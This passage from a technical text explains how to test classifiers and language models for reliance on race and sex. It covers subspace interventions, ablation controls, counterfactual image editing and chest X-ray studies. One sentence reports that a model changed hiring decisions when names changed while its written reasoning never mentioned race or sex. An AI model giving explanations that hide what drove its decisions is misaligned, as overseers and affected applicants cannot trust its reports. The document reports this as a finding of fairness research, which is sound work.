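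| Attribute, and its link with mood in the training data | Change in the text | CausaLM | Plain removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, no link | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, strong link | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |
| Sex, no link | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Sex, strong link | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |

Plain removal, the method Elazar and colleagues used, suggested heavy reliance on race when there was almost none. CausaLM's estimate was much closer to the true value. CausaLM trains a second copy of BERT to remove information about one attribute while keeping information about another that the tester chooses, such as sex in a test for race. Feder and colleagues think plain removal did badly because it does nothing to preserve other attributes.

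CausaLM trains a new classifier on the altered copy of BERT and compares its predictions with the original classifier's, so part of the difference may come from retraining. This is a drawback for someone testing a finished classifier, who can avoid it by editing that classifier's activations while it runs.

### Searching for a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, edited two small language models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, in this way. They asked each model yes-or-no questions about invented applicants to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. University applicants were described by their grade average and how many clubs and strong recommendation letters they had. Job applicants were described by their years of experience, degree and number of referrals. As in a résumé audit, only the name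 signalled race, with 100 names each for Asian, Black, Latino and White applicants.

They used distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), to find where the models encoded race. This method searches for a subspace that has the right effect on the output, rather than training a probe to predict race.

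1. Run the model on a source applicant and on a target applicant, who usually have different qualifications as well as different names.
2. In the target's representation, replace the part that lies in a candidate subspace with the source's part, and let the later layers run.
3. Compare the answer with the one the model gives when the tester puts the source's name on the target's application.
4. Adjust the subspace so that the two answers agree more often.

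If H(t) and H(s) are the representations of the target and the source, the replacement in the second step is

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s).

P keeps only the part of a representation inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps only the part outside it. In the small example, the target's representation is (4, 3) and the source's is (2, 1). Replacing only the target's race coordinate with the source's gives (4, 1), which sums to 5, so the answer changes from yes to no. Copying the source's whole representation would also copy her lower qualification.

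*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the search first learns new axes for the representation, which solves the problem of mixed coordinates. The size of the subspace is a separate choice, though a later version of the search, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it during training as well. Nguyen and Tan got their best results with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072.

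Interchange accuracy is the share of test pairs on which replacing the subspace gives the same answer as changing the name in the text. Nguyen and Tan balanced the test cases, so guessing would score about 50%. Gemma's best accuracy was 85% in admissions and 84% in hiring, both at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt, just before the model answers. At the last token of the name, its accuracy was at most 66%, perhaps because names differ in length and the source's and target's tokens don't line up. LLaMA's best accuracy was just over 70%.

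These figures show that the subspace carries much of a name's effect on the decision. Calling it a race subspace is a slightly stronger claim, because the search picks up anything about a name that changes the decision, including the sex or social class it suggests.

### Averaging and removal in Gemma and LLaMA

Nguyen and Tan then tried two ways of reducing bias. Averaging replaces the part of each applicant's representation that lies in the race subspace with the average over applicants of all races. Removal sets that part to zero.

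To compute their bias score, they get a decision for each of the four races with the same qualifications, and take the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. They then average over all sets of qualifications and multiply by 100. A set of qualifications contributes 43.3 if one race gets a different decision from the other three, and 50 if the races split two against two. Gemma's original score of 13.54 in admissions therefore means that between 27% and 31% of the sets got different decisions for different names. Some of those differences may not be due to race, since two names from the same group can also get different decisions.

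| Gemma | Bias score | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions: original | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Admissions: averaging | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Admissions: removal | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
| Hiring: original | 8.55 | 63.75% | 62.00% | 62.25% | 69.50% |
| Hiring: averaging | 5.31 | 66.00% | 67.50% | 67.25% | 66.00% |
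| Hiring: removal | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods worked in admissions, but removal worked better. In hiring, removal made the classifier reject every applicant, which gave it a perfect bias score. A reference value of zero did the same in the small example.

Removing a random 500-dimensional subspace also made the model reject everyone, in both hiring and admissions. The hiring result from removing the race subspace is therefore what general damage would produce, so it isn't evidence about race. The admissions result is more informative, because acceptance rates stayed reasonable after removing the race subspace but not after removing a random one. Averaging the whole representation barely helped in admissions (11.94) and made hiring much worse (29.30). Nguyen and Tan don't report averaging within a random subspace, which would have been the closest control for their best method.

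In hiring, averaging brought the acceptance rates within 1.5 points of each other, but a bias score of 5.31 means that more than one profile in ten still got different answers depending on the name.

Simply telling the model to be fair did worse. Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in admissions from 13.54 to 19.60, and several stronger instructions led it to reject nearly everyone.

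With LLaMA, averaging cut the admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58 but reversed the order of the groups, so that White applicants did best and Asian applicants worst. In hiring, it raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84. Acceptance fell from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 85% for White applicants. If everyone has the same value inside the subspace, any remaining gap must come from information outside it. That information may already have favoured White applicants before averaging, with the information inside the subspace more than offsetting it.

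### A new prompt format

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether the subspace they had found in Gemma's admissions decisions would work elsewhere. When they presented the same kind of application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging reduced the bias score from 9.50 to 3.11, but it also reduced the acceptance rate from about 41% to under 4%. With so few acceptances, the score can't exceed about 6.5. Relative to the maximum possible at each acceptance rate, bias therefore increased from a fifth to nearly half.

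Oddly, the reverse transfer worked better. A subspace from the bulleted format reduced bias in the paragraph format from 10.94 to 6.44, with little change in acceptance.

Much of the improvement from using the admissions subspace on hiring decisions may have nothing to do with race. Averaging cut the score from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised acceptance by only 4 points, but removing a random subspace also cut the score, to 3.95, with a similar rise in acceptance. In the earlier test, which edited Gemma one layer later, removing a random subspace had made the model reject every job applicant. One random subspace is evidently an unreliable control, so a tester should draw many.

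When the application stated the applicant's race, averaging cut the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire representation did almost as well, at 5.05. Nguyen and Tan conclude that race representations are specific to the setting. A tester therefore needs to repeat the search, or at least the interchange test, whenever the prompt changes, because a low flip rate in a new format may only mean that she replaced the wrong part of the representation.

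### When a successful replacement misleads

A replacement can change the decision even though the network doesn't normally use the part the tester replaced. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose one layer has two coordinates. The first is 2 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the decision if it changed, but it is normally 0 for every applicant.

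Along the diagonal direction, both coordinates rise together. Swapping group 0's value along the diagonal into an applicant from group 1 changes her coordinates from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This is the first swap that changes the second coordinate, which may in turn change the answer. If the network uses race somewhere else, a search for subspaces that reproduce the effect of a new name could select this diagonal, although the network doesn't use it to encode race.

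Averaging along the same diagonal would change group 0 from (2, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) and group 1 from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The groups would then differ in the second coordinate, where before they were equal. This is another way averaging could reverse a bias, as it did with LLaMA.

Makelov and colleagues found such subspaces in a real language model, inside the parts of each layer called MLPs. They argue that the problem is less likely in the residual stream, the running total that every layer takes as input and adds to. This is somewhat reassuring, because Nguyen and Tan searched there. But Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where the best possible edits at random places in a language model changed its behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited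 place encodes the behaviour.

A successful edit is not enough to show that a classifier relies on race, though someone who only wants fairer decisions may not mind where the edit acts as long as it keeps working. The evidence is stronger if replacing the race representation leaves the decision unchanged when changing the name would too, and if the replacement also works for signals of race that were not used to find the representation.

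### Hiring decisions in a realistic context

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested replacement on such signals. They took 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest Black or White, male or female candidates. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, the models' interview rates hardly differed between groups. But when the prompt also described the company using text from its public careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

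Gemma 2B had favoured White applicants, so the direction of bias depends on the model and the setting. A more recent study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), also finds preferences for Black and female candidates, along with a penalty for disabled candidates. It traces both to the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in a job advert led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to mark them down.

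To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks subtracted the average activity for one group from the average for the other, using a separate set of invented decisions. They did the same for sex. They then moved each representation to the midpoint between the groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Here v is the original activity, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, v · u is how far v extends along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. In the small example, u is the race coordinate and b is 2, so (4, 3) and (4, 1) both become (4, 2). They made this edit at every token in every layer, which leaves the network fewer places to recover the information than editing one token in one layer would.

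The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Setting the direction to zero rather than the midpoint worked for two of the model families in early trials but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint, they could still give valid answers, although the smaller Gemma-3 model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points.

The midpoint did change how many candidates some models accepted. In the realistic setting, the smaller Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this increase. If two equally large groups have acceptance rates 12 points apart, raising the lower rate to match the higher one adds only 6 points to the overall rate. Closing gaps of that size for both race and sex would add at most 12 points, less than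 the 13.5 observed.

Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that their direction represents race comes from anonymous résumés. They removed the names and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the midpoint replacement greatly reduced the gap, even though the data used to find the direction did not involve these colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but a direction learned from other signals of race would be less likely to remove an effect of prestige.

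Reading a model's explanations could not replace these tests. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, without mentioning race or sex in its written reasoning.

A classifier may pass a fairness test in one setting but still be influenced by a protected attribute in another. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that race, sex and social class shifted several models' internal representation of how competent a user is, even when the outputs showed no gap. Directly changing that representation altered hiring decisions. This is a good reason to test with the prompts an employer will use, but it would be wrong to report it as present discrimination.

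### A gender direction in images

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, removed a gender direction from the image representation at a middle layer of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They showed the model pictures of people at work whose sex could not be seen, for example because no face was visible, and asked it to guess male or female. To get the gender direction, they subtracted the model's average representation of words such as "man" and "father" from its average for words such as "woman" and "mother".

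With 20 images per occupation, the share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 50% to 40% for librarians. It stayed at zero for firefighters. The drop amounts to 7 images for nurses and only 2 for librarians.

Removal did not make the predictions neutral. The model already predicted "male" for most occupations, so it may have defaulted to "male" once it lost the information that suggested a woman. But general damage to the representation could have had the same effect.

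Removing a random direction would help to separate these explanations, but the team used a random control only in a different test, which added a direction instead of removing one. They built a female direction from pictures of men and women and added it to images from three occupations. "Female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of equal size changed the rate by only a few points. This is good evidence that this effect is specific to the female direction, but weaker evidence about the removal, which used a different direction and might do a different kind of damage.

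### What each reference value estimates

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing part of a representation. Deletion removes information about the person, while spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the person as someone else or gives it a combination that did not occur in training. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least. In tests on a small language model, this constant typically did only 11% of the damage that zero did, 33% of the damage that the average did, and 18% of the damage that a random value did. Most of a component's apparent importance under the usual replacements therefore came from spoofing.

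A fairness test that swaps in the other group's value deliberately spoofs the network into treating the applicant as a member of that group. The swap risks creating an impossible combination, such as a representation that encodes one race in the replaced part and another race everywhere else.

| Reference value | What the change in decisions estimates | Controls it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Other group's value | Reliance on the difference between the groups, with the rest of the representation fixed at that point | A value from another member of the same group; a check that qualifications stay the same; the same change made in the input, where possible |
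| Average or midpoint | The effect of giving everyone one intermediate value | Acceptance rates for each group; averaging in random subspaces of the same size; a second average with a different mix of groups |
| Zero | The loss of the information, plus any harm from a value the network may never have met | Removal of many random subspaces of the same size; accuracy on unrelated tasks; a test of whether restoring the attribute restores performance |
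| A random person's value | How often decisions change when the value no longer matches the person, given this mix of groups | Many repeated draws; separate results for draws from the same group and from the other group |

For measuring reliance, the other group's value is usually the best choice, with the swap made in both directions. Substituting a value from someone else in the same group shows how many decisions change because of ordinary differences between people. If swapping between groups changes 20% of decisions and swapping within a group changes 15%, only about 5 percentage points are evidence of reliance on race.

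The average is more useful for correcting a classifier than for measuring it, because it can leave one group's decisions unchanged. Li and Janson's constant has a similar limitation. In the small example, every constant changes half of the decisions. But if 80% of applicants belonged to group 0, the constants that changed the fewest decisions would make the classifier accept everyone, and if 80% belonged to group 1, they would make it reject everyone. Choosing the value that changes the fewest decisions extends the larger group's treatment to the smaller group, whether or not that treatment is right.

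## What counts as changing a protected attribute in an image

Unlike a table, a photograph has no column for sex that a tester could overwrite, because the information is spread over many pixels. The tester therefore has to decide what sex consists of in a photograph before changing it.

The dataset's label doesn't determine what counts as changing a protected attribute in an image. In tabular data, people have usually reported their own sex or race. In a collection of celebrity photographs such as CelebA, an annotator labeled each picture by looking at it, so the label is an effect of the picture. If annotators relied partly on hair length, shortening a woman's hair in the picture could change her label without changing anything else about her.

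### The causal graph of an image

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) draw the causal graph of an image in three layers. The top layer contains latent attributes, such as sex and hair colour. Each attribute produces a visible component, such as an Adam's apple or the hair in the picture, and the components together make up the image. Arrows can run between the latent attributes.

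*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) gives the example causal graph Young → Grey hair → Image. To make someone older under this graph, the tester follows the usual three steps: she infers everything about the picture that the labelled attributes don't explain, such as the pose and the background, then changes the person's age, and finally recomputes hair colour from its equation and redraws the picture.

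The top layer raises the same disputes about which arrows to draw as a causal graph for tabular data does. Images add the problem of deciding which visible components belong to the protected attribute. Jung and colleagues argue that sex in a table usually means something fixed at birth, so whatever correlates with it is probably its effect. In an image, sex means a set of visible characteristics, and other things can correlate with those characteristics without being caused by them.

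### Changing the sex of one face

Suppose an employer uses a classifier to score applicants' photographs and invites everyone who scores at least 5. One applicant, who has long hair and wears make-up and a blouse, scores 6. In the invented example below, a tester makes her look more like a man one step at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

| Change | Score | Invited? | What the test now measures |
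|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Yes | |
| Bone structure | 6 | Yes | Reliance on the shape of the face |
| Add stubble | 4 | No | Reliance on bodily signs of sex |
| Remove make-up | 3 | No | Reliance on bodily signs and make-up |
| Shorten hair | 5 | Yes | Reliance on bodily signs, make-up and hairstyle |
| Replace blouse with shirt and tie | 7 | Yes | Reliance on her whole appearance |

The decision stays the same if a tester changes only the bone structure or changes everything. If she stops after the stubble or the make-up, the applicant loses the interview. The classifier is the same in every row, so "the decision didn't change when we changed her sex" means little without a list of what changed.

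Jung and colleagues had to write such a list to check edited photographs. They started with 20 masculine and feminine features suggested by a language model, and with advice from fairness experts they kept nine: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, fullness of the lips, and hairline. They then added make-up, though they didn't consider it a sex characteristic. Their editing program tended to remove make-up when it made a woman look like a man, and they didn't want to reject pictures for that alone. This was a sensible compromise, but it means a classifier that responds only to make-up could fail their test for sex.

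On almost any view, sex affects bone structure. Facial hair is more complicated, because a man's beard also depends on whether he shaved. Giving every woman a beard would test something different from changing her sex, because many of the counterfactual men should be clean-shaven.

The choice of attribute matters most for hair length. Jung and colleagues treat hair length as correlated with sex but not caused by it. That is right if "sex" means physical traits such as jaws and beards, which don't affect hair length. But if it means being a woman in a society that expects women to have long hair, hair length is an effect of sex, as are make-up and clothing. These are two different attributes, and under the second, counterfactual fairness requires the hair to change along with the face. A tester who accepts judgements based on clothing, for example because the job has a dress code, can still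 treat clothing as a resolving variable.

Other features are only correlated with sex, on either reading. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, describe a set of photographs in which most of the men are old and most of the women are young. Sex doesn't cause age, so a tester who changes the sex should leave the age alone. An editing program that has learned only the correlation may also make the face look older when it changes a woman into a man, and a classifier that marks down older people would then appear to discriminate against men.

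The most informative report would give the flip rate for several rows of the table. If the tester can run only one version, she should pick the one that matches the complaint. For example, if the complaint is that the employer penalises women for looking feminine, she needs the version that includes hair and make-up.

### Skin tone is not race

The brightness of skin in a photograph depends on both how much light falls on it and what share of that light it reflects. Skin that reflects 30% of a light of strength 200 looks as bright as skin that reflects 60% of a light of strength 100. Darkening the whole photograph therefore has the same effect as dimming the light. To make the skin tone itself darker, the tester has to darken the face and hands and leave the rest of the image, such as a white shirt, as it is.

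Even a perfect edit of this kind tests reliance on skin tone alone, which is only one of the elements that make up race. A classifier could rely on hair texture or nose shape instead of skin tone. It could also rely on skin tone without using it as a proxy for race, for instance by giving lower scores to anyone with a tan. Dash and colleagues test an attractiveness classifier using CelebA's "pale skin" label, so their result is about complexion, which varies a lot within every racial group.

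As with sex, the tester can change features in stages, perhaps starting with skin tone, then adding facial features and hair texture, then hairstyle and clothing. Changing only skin tone may be enough to test a skin cancer classifier, since the worry there is that moles look different on darker skin. Testing a hiring tool probably requires changing more features.

It is also less clear whether race causes skin tone than whether sex causes bone structure. Race causes skin tone if "race" means ancestry, but skin tone is one of the causes of race if "race" means how other people classify someone. Under the second definition, a tester who followed the rule "change the attribute and its effects, and keep everything else" would have to leave skin tone unchanged, which is absurd for a test on photographs. It is better to describe the edit as changing a signal of race, as Weinberger does for names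 on résumés, and to say which signal.

### What images and labels can't settle

Even when the tester has chosen the list of features and has a label for each, she can't work out from the data what one person's counterfactual photograph should look like. Pan and Bareinboim show this with an example in which 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Those percentages don't determine how likely a young man who isn't grey would be to go grey if we made him old.

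| Assumption about hair | Chance that he goes grey |
|---|---|
| Age has no effect on hair, and a hidden factor explains the correlation | 0% |
| Anyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old | 25% |
| Hair colour when young is unrelated to hair colour when old | 40% |

All three models fit the same photographs and labels perfectly. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and labels almost never determine the counterfactual image.

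A causal graph helps, but it provably isn't enough either. Drawing an arrow from age to hair and ruling out the hidden factor eliminates the answer of 0%, but the answer could still be anywhere between 25% and 50%. Suppose that 20 of 100 young people are grey, and that 40 would be grey if they were all old. At one extreme, the 20 stay grey and another 20 come from the 80 who weren't grey, which is 25% of the 80. At the other, the 20 all lose their grey hair and all 40 come from the 80, which is 50%.

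An extra assumption can give an exact answer. If ageing never turns grey hair back to its old colour, the answer is 25%. That assumption seems safe for hair, and it makes the 40% that Pan and Bareinboim use as the true value look odd, because in their model 60% of grey young people would not be grey if they were old. For other features, there may be no such obvious assumption.

The same arithmetic applies to sex and hair length. Suppose 20% of the men and 60% of the women in a dataset have long hair, and a classifier approves only people with long hair. Among short-haired men, the flip rate is 0 if sex doesn't affect hair length. If it does, and no hidden factor affects both, the flip rate is between 50% and 75%. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

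The problem is worse for features without labels. In another of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, half of the young people and half of the old people are smiling. These data fit with a model in which age has no effect on smiling, so our young man would keep his expression if we changed his age. They fit just as well with a model in which changing anyone's age reverses their expression, so everyone who smiles when young would frown when old. The second model is implausible, but we need background knowledge to rule it out.

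Pan and Bareinboim's remedy is a weaker requirement. The user names a "care set" of features that matter, and the program has to keep the probabilities for those features inside the possible range. If the user cares only about age and sex, the requirement is exact, because making someone older can't change their sex. They prove that any model of this kind that fits the data and is consistent with the graph meets the requirement.

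The researchers tested this on pictures of coloured digits, for which they had written the equations themselves. When an editing program turns a red 3 with a blue bar into a 6, the digit should stay red, and the bar should disappear at least 66% of the time. Their own program met both conditions. The three programs they compared it with changed the colour, kept the bar too often, or both.

For a fairness test, the care set should contain every feature that could affect the classifier's output. The tester usually doesn't know what those features are, and is running the test partly to find out. If the classifier responds to smiling and she has left smiling out of the set, some of the flips she counts may come from changed expressions.

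### Work since 2024

Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, set three requirements for a valid edit. The chosen feature must change, the features it affects must change by the right amount, and everything else must stay the same. In their example, a woman stands in a garden on a sunny day. If an edit changes the weather to rain, her age and pose should stay the same, but she may now be holding an umbrella. Ordinary editing programs either change her age as well, because rain and youth are correlated in the training images, or preserve the scene so strictly that the umbrella never appears.

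This version needs fewer labels. The user must label the feature to be changed and enough other features, such as age in the umbrella example, to account for its spurious correlations. The guarantees then extend to some unlabelled features, including the umbrella. But for features that the edit affects, the guarantees cover only direct effects whose other causes stay the same.

*FlexCausal* (2026) penalizes violations of this kind of consistency during training, whereas Pan and Bareinboim used it mainly to check results. The user must still decide which causal graph to draw. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), a study of counterfactual medical images, the method that relied on a causal graph generally did best when the graph was right, but its results got worse when the researchers reversed the arrows. A tester who wrongly treats hair length as a cause of sex should expect a similar decline,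 even with the best editing program.

### Race in chest X-rays

So far we have assumed that someone can list the visible features. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a case where nobody can. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. They then tried to explain this by predicting race from other information about the patients and from degraded X-rays.

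| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 or less |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 or less |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 or less |
| X-rays without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |

In most cases, the networks could recognise race from one ninth of the picture nearly as well as from all of it. They could still do so after filtering had removed so much that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were looking at an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature or region responsible. Their network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group had an AUC of only 0.75, which suggests that disease matters more than the table implies, although a smaller training set might explain part of that drop.

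Self-reported race can be connected to an X-ray only through patients' bodies, their living conditions or the way hospitals take the picture, and each connection implies a different counterfactual. For example, if a hospital X-rays Black patients in bed more often, we have to decide whether changing a Black patient's race to White should also change her position in the picture. Pan and Bareinboim's framework doesn't help here, because it assumes that one can identify every labelled feature from the image with certainty.

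Later research suggests that the way hospitals take the picture helps networks recognize race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by William Lotter in which technical settings such as the angle of view contributed a lot to recognizing race. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, attributes the networks' success at this task largely to non-biological differences. A study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that networks predicted race less accurately than age or sex and did worse at other hospitals.

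Gichoya and colleagues found that recognition survived when all the pictures came from one machine or one hospital. This is evidence against a simple difference in equipment as the explanation, but staff can still take pictures from different angles with the same machine. The explanation may well be a mixture of causes, and a tester can't yet list the features that an edit would have to change.

### Do disease classifiers use race?

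A classifier trained to detect disease might use race as a shortcut. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a probe to predict race from the features of a network that had learned to detect disease. The probe's AUC was 0.86.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that this test, like any probe, can't show that the network uses race. If disease depends on the sum of two features and race on their difference, the same two features can predict both perfectly even when disease and race are unrelated. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the team also found that race was about as easy to predict from a network trained on everyday photographs as from one trained on disease, which suggests that training on disease had added little information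 about race.

The other evidence for a shortcut was a difference in error rates between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that classifiers more often labelled ill patients as healthy if they were from under-served groups, including Black patients. Glocker and colleagues suspected that the make-up of the test data partly explained this difference. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 25% of ill young patients and 15% of ill old patients as healthy, whatever their race. If 80% of the ill Black patients and 50% of the ill White patients are young, it will miss illness in 23% of the ill Black patients and 20% of the ill White patients.

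They therefore resampled the test data so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and rates of disease. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are public collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals.

| Measure | Dataset | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled "no finding" | CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
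| Wrongly labelled "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs detected | CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Fluid around the lungs detected | MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling removed most of the gap in wrongly cleared patients but none of the gap in detecting fluid. Black patients also had fewer false alarms for fluid, so the classifier seems to give them lower fluid scores in general.

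The gaps were about the same size when Glocker and colleagues trained a classifier on one collection and tested it on the other. They take this as a sign that the gaps come from the test data rather than the classifier. This is weaker evidence than resampling, because a classifier could learn the same bias from either collection. But resampling holds age and disease rates fixed, so it can't detect unfairness that works through them. Matching the groups on a few recorded variables is also not the same as changing one patient's race.

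*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* compares many classifiers to check whether those that encode a protected attribute more strongly also have larger gaps between groups, which would make it more plausible that they use the attribute as a shortcut. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds that disease classifiers for X-rays and for images of eyes and skin all encode such attributes, and argues that this leads to unfair gaps. Large general-purpose models may be more of a concern than disease classifiers, since Glocker's team found clearer racial differences in the features of one such model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023).

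Sutariya and Petersen instead changed the images, training classifiers on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, some of them cropped to a box around the lungs or with everything outside the lungs blacked out. When they tested the classifiers on CheXpert, cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race from the classifier's features from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out the area outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696. On new patients from MIMIC-CXR, neither change affected race prediction much.

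These changes are small and concern what the classifier encodes, so Glocker's objection applies to them too. But cropping is at least an intervention that a tester can describe exactly. She can test other suspected causes in the same way, for example by checking whether the diagnosis changes between X-rays of the same patient taken from different angles. A change would show that the classifier relies on the angle, which is a proxy for race only to the extent that hospitals position patients of different races differently.

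## Making counterfactual face images and auditing a classifier with them

A tester can list the features that indicate race in a face, which nobody can yet do for a chest X-ray. Several teams have audited classifiers by generating images of faces that differ only in the listed features. These images are hard to make because image generators learn from photographs in which sex, hair, make-up and age are correlated.

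### The steps of an audit

1. List the features that the edit should change and those that should stay the same, before seeing any results.
2. Generate the counterfactual pairs, or a series of copies in which the attribute changes by degrees.
3. Show the images to people who don't know what the edit was for. Ask whether the attribute changed, whether anything else did, and whether the true answer is still the same.
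4. Run the classifier on every image with the same settings.
5. Compute the flip rate, counting flips in each direction separately. For a series, also compute the slope, which is how much the output changes per unit of the attribute.
6. Repeat the last two steps with edits that should not matter, such as mirroring the picture.

Skipping the human check can badly distort the flip rate. Suppose a tester makes 100 pairs of images to find out whether a smile detector depends on apparent age, and the detector's answer flips in 10 of them. In 4 of those 10, the editing program also closed the person's mouth, so the person smiles in only one picture and the detector's answer was right to change. The tester should remove these 4 pairs from both the flips and the total, which leaves 6 flips in 96 pairs, or 6.3% instead of 10%.

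People need to check all the pairs, including those that did not flip. If the program closed the mouth in 4 other pairs and the detector missed it, only 92 pairs are valid and the rate is 6.5%. Edits that do too little cause the opposite error. If 20 of those 92 pairs show no visible change of age and none of them flipped, the rate for the rest is 6 in 72, or 8.3%. The small sample matters more than these corrections, since 6 flips in 96 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 13%.

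### Moving along a direction in latent space

The earliest of these audits used generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and a second network learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. To find a direction for make-up, the tester fits a linear classifier that separates the codes of faces with make-up from the codes of faces without it. Moving a code at right angles to the classifier's boundary then adds or removes make-up.

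Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a smile classifier in this way. They trained both the classifier and the generator on CelebA, and found each direction from 800 pictures with the attribute and 800 without it. With z for the latent code, G for the generator, d for the direction and f for the classifier's score, they measured

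score sensitivity = average of f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)).

The score changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved. It changed more for faces that started with a score between 0.3 and 0.7, which are also the ones most likely to cross the cut-off of 0.5. The flip rate therefore depends partly on how many test faces start near the cut-off, which is a good reason to report the change in score too.

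Some predictions flipped when Denton and colleagues changed a face's age, make-up, hair colour or stubble, although the mouth looked almost the same. But they judged this similarity by eye, without outside raters. Adding make-up also often changed the hair, so a flip after a make-up edit could be a response to hair. The team presented the study as a proof of concept, and chose not to edit CelebA's "Male" label because doing so would treat a set of conventional signs as gender.

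Editing one attribute also changes another when their directions in the latent space are not at right angles. Suppose a latent code has two numbers. The gender score is the first, and the hair-length score is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Moving one unit in the hair direction, (0.6, 0.8), raises the hair score by 1 but also raises the gender score by 0.6. Moving by (0, 1.25) raises the hair score by 1 without changing the gender score. This correction, called orthogonalization, only holds fixed the attributes that the tester has labelled.

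### Transects and the parliamentarians

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used orthogonalization to build transects, grids of generated faces in which one attribute changes along each axis. Without orthogonalization, shortening a face's hair also made the face look more masculine. They made 1,000 transects of eight faces each, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

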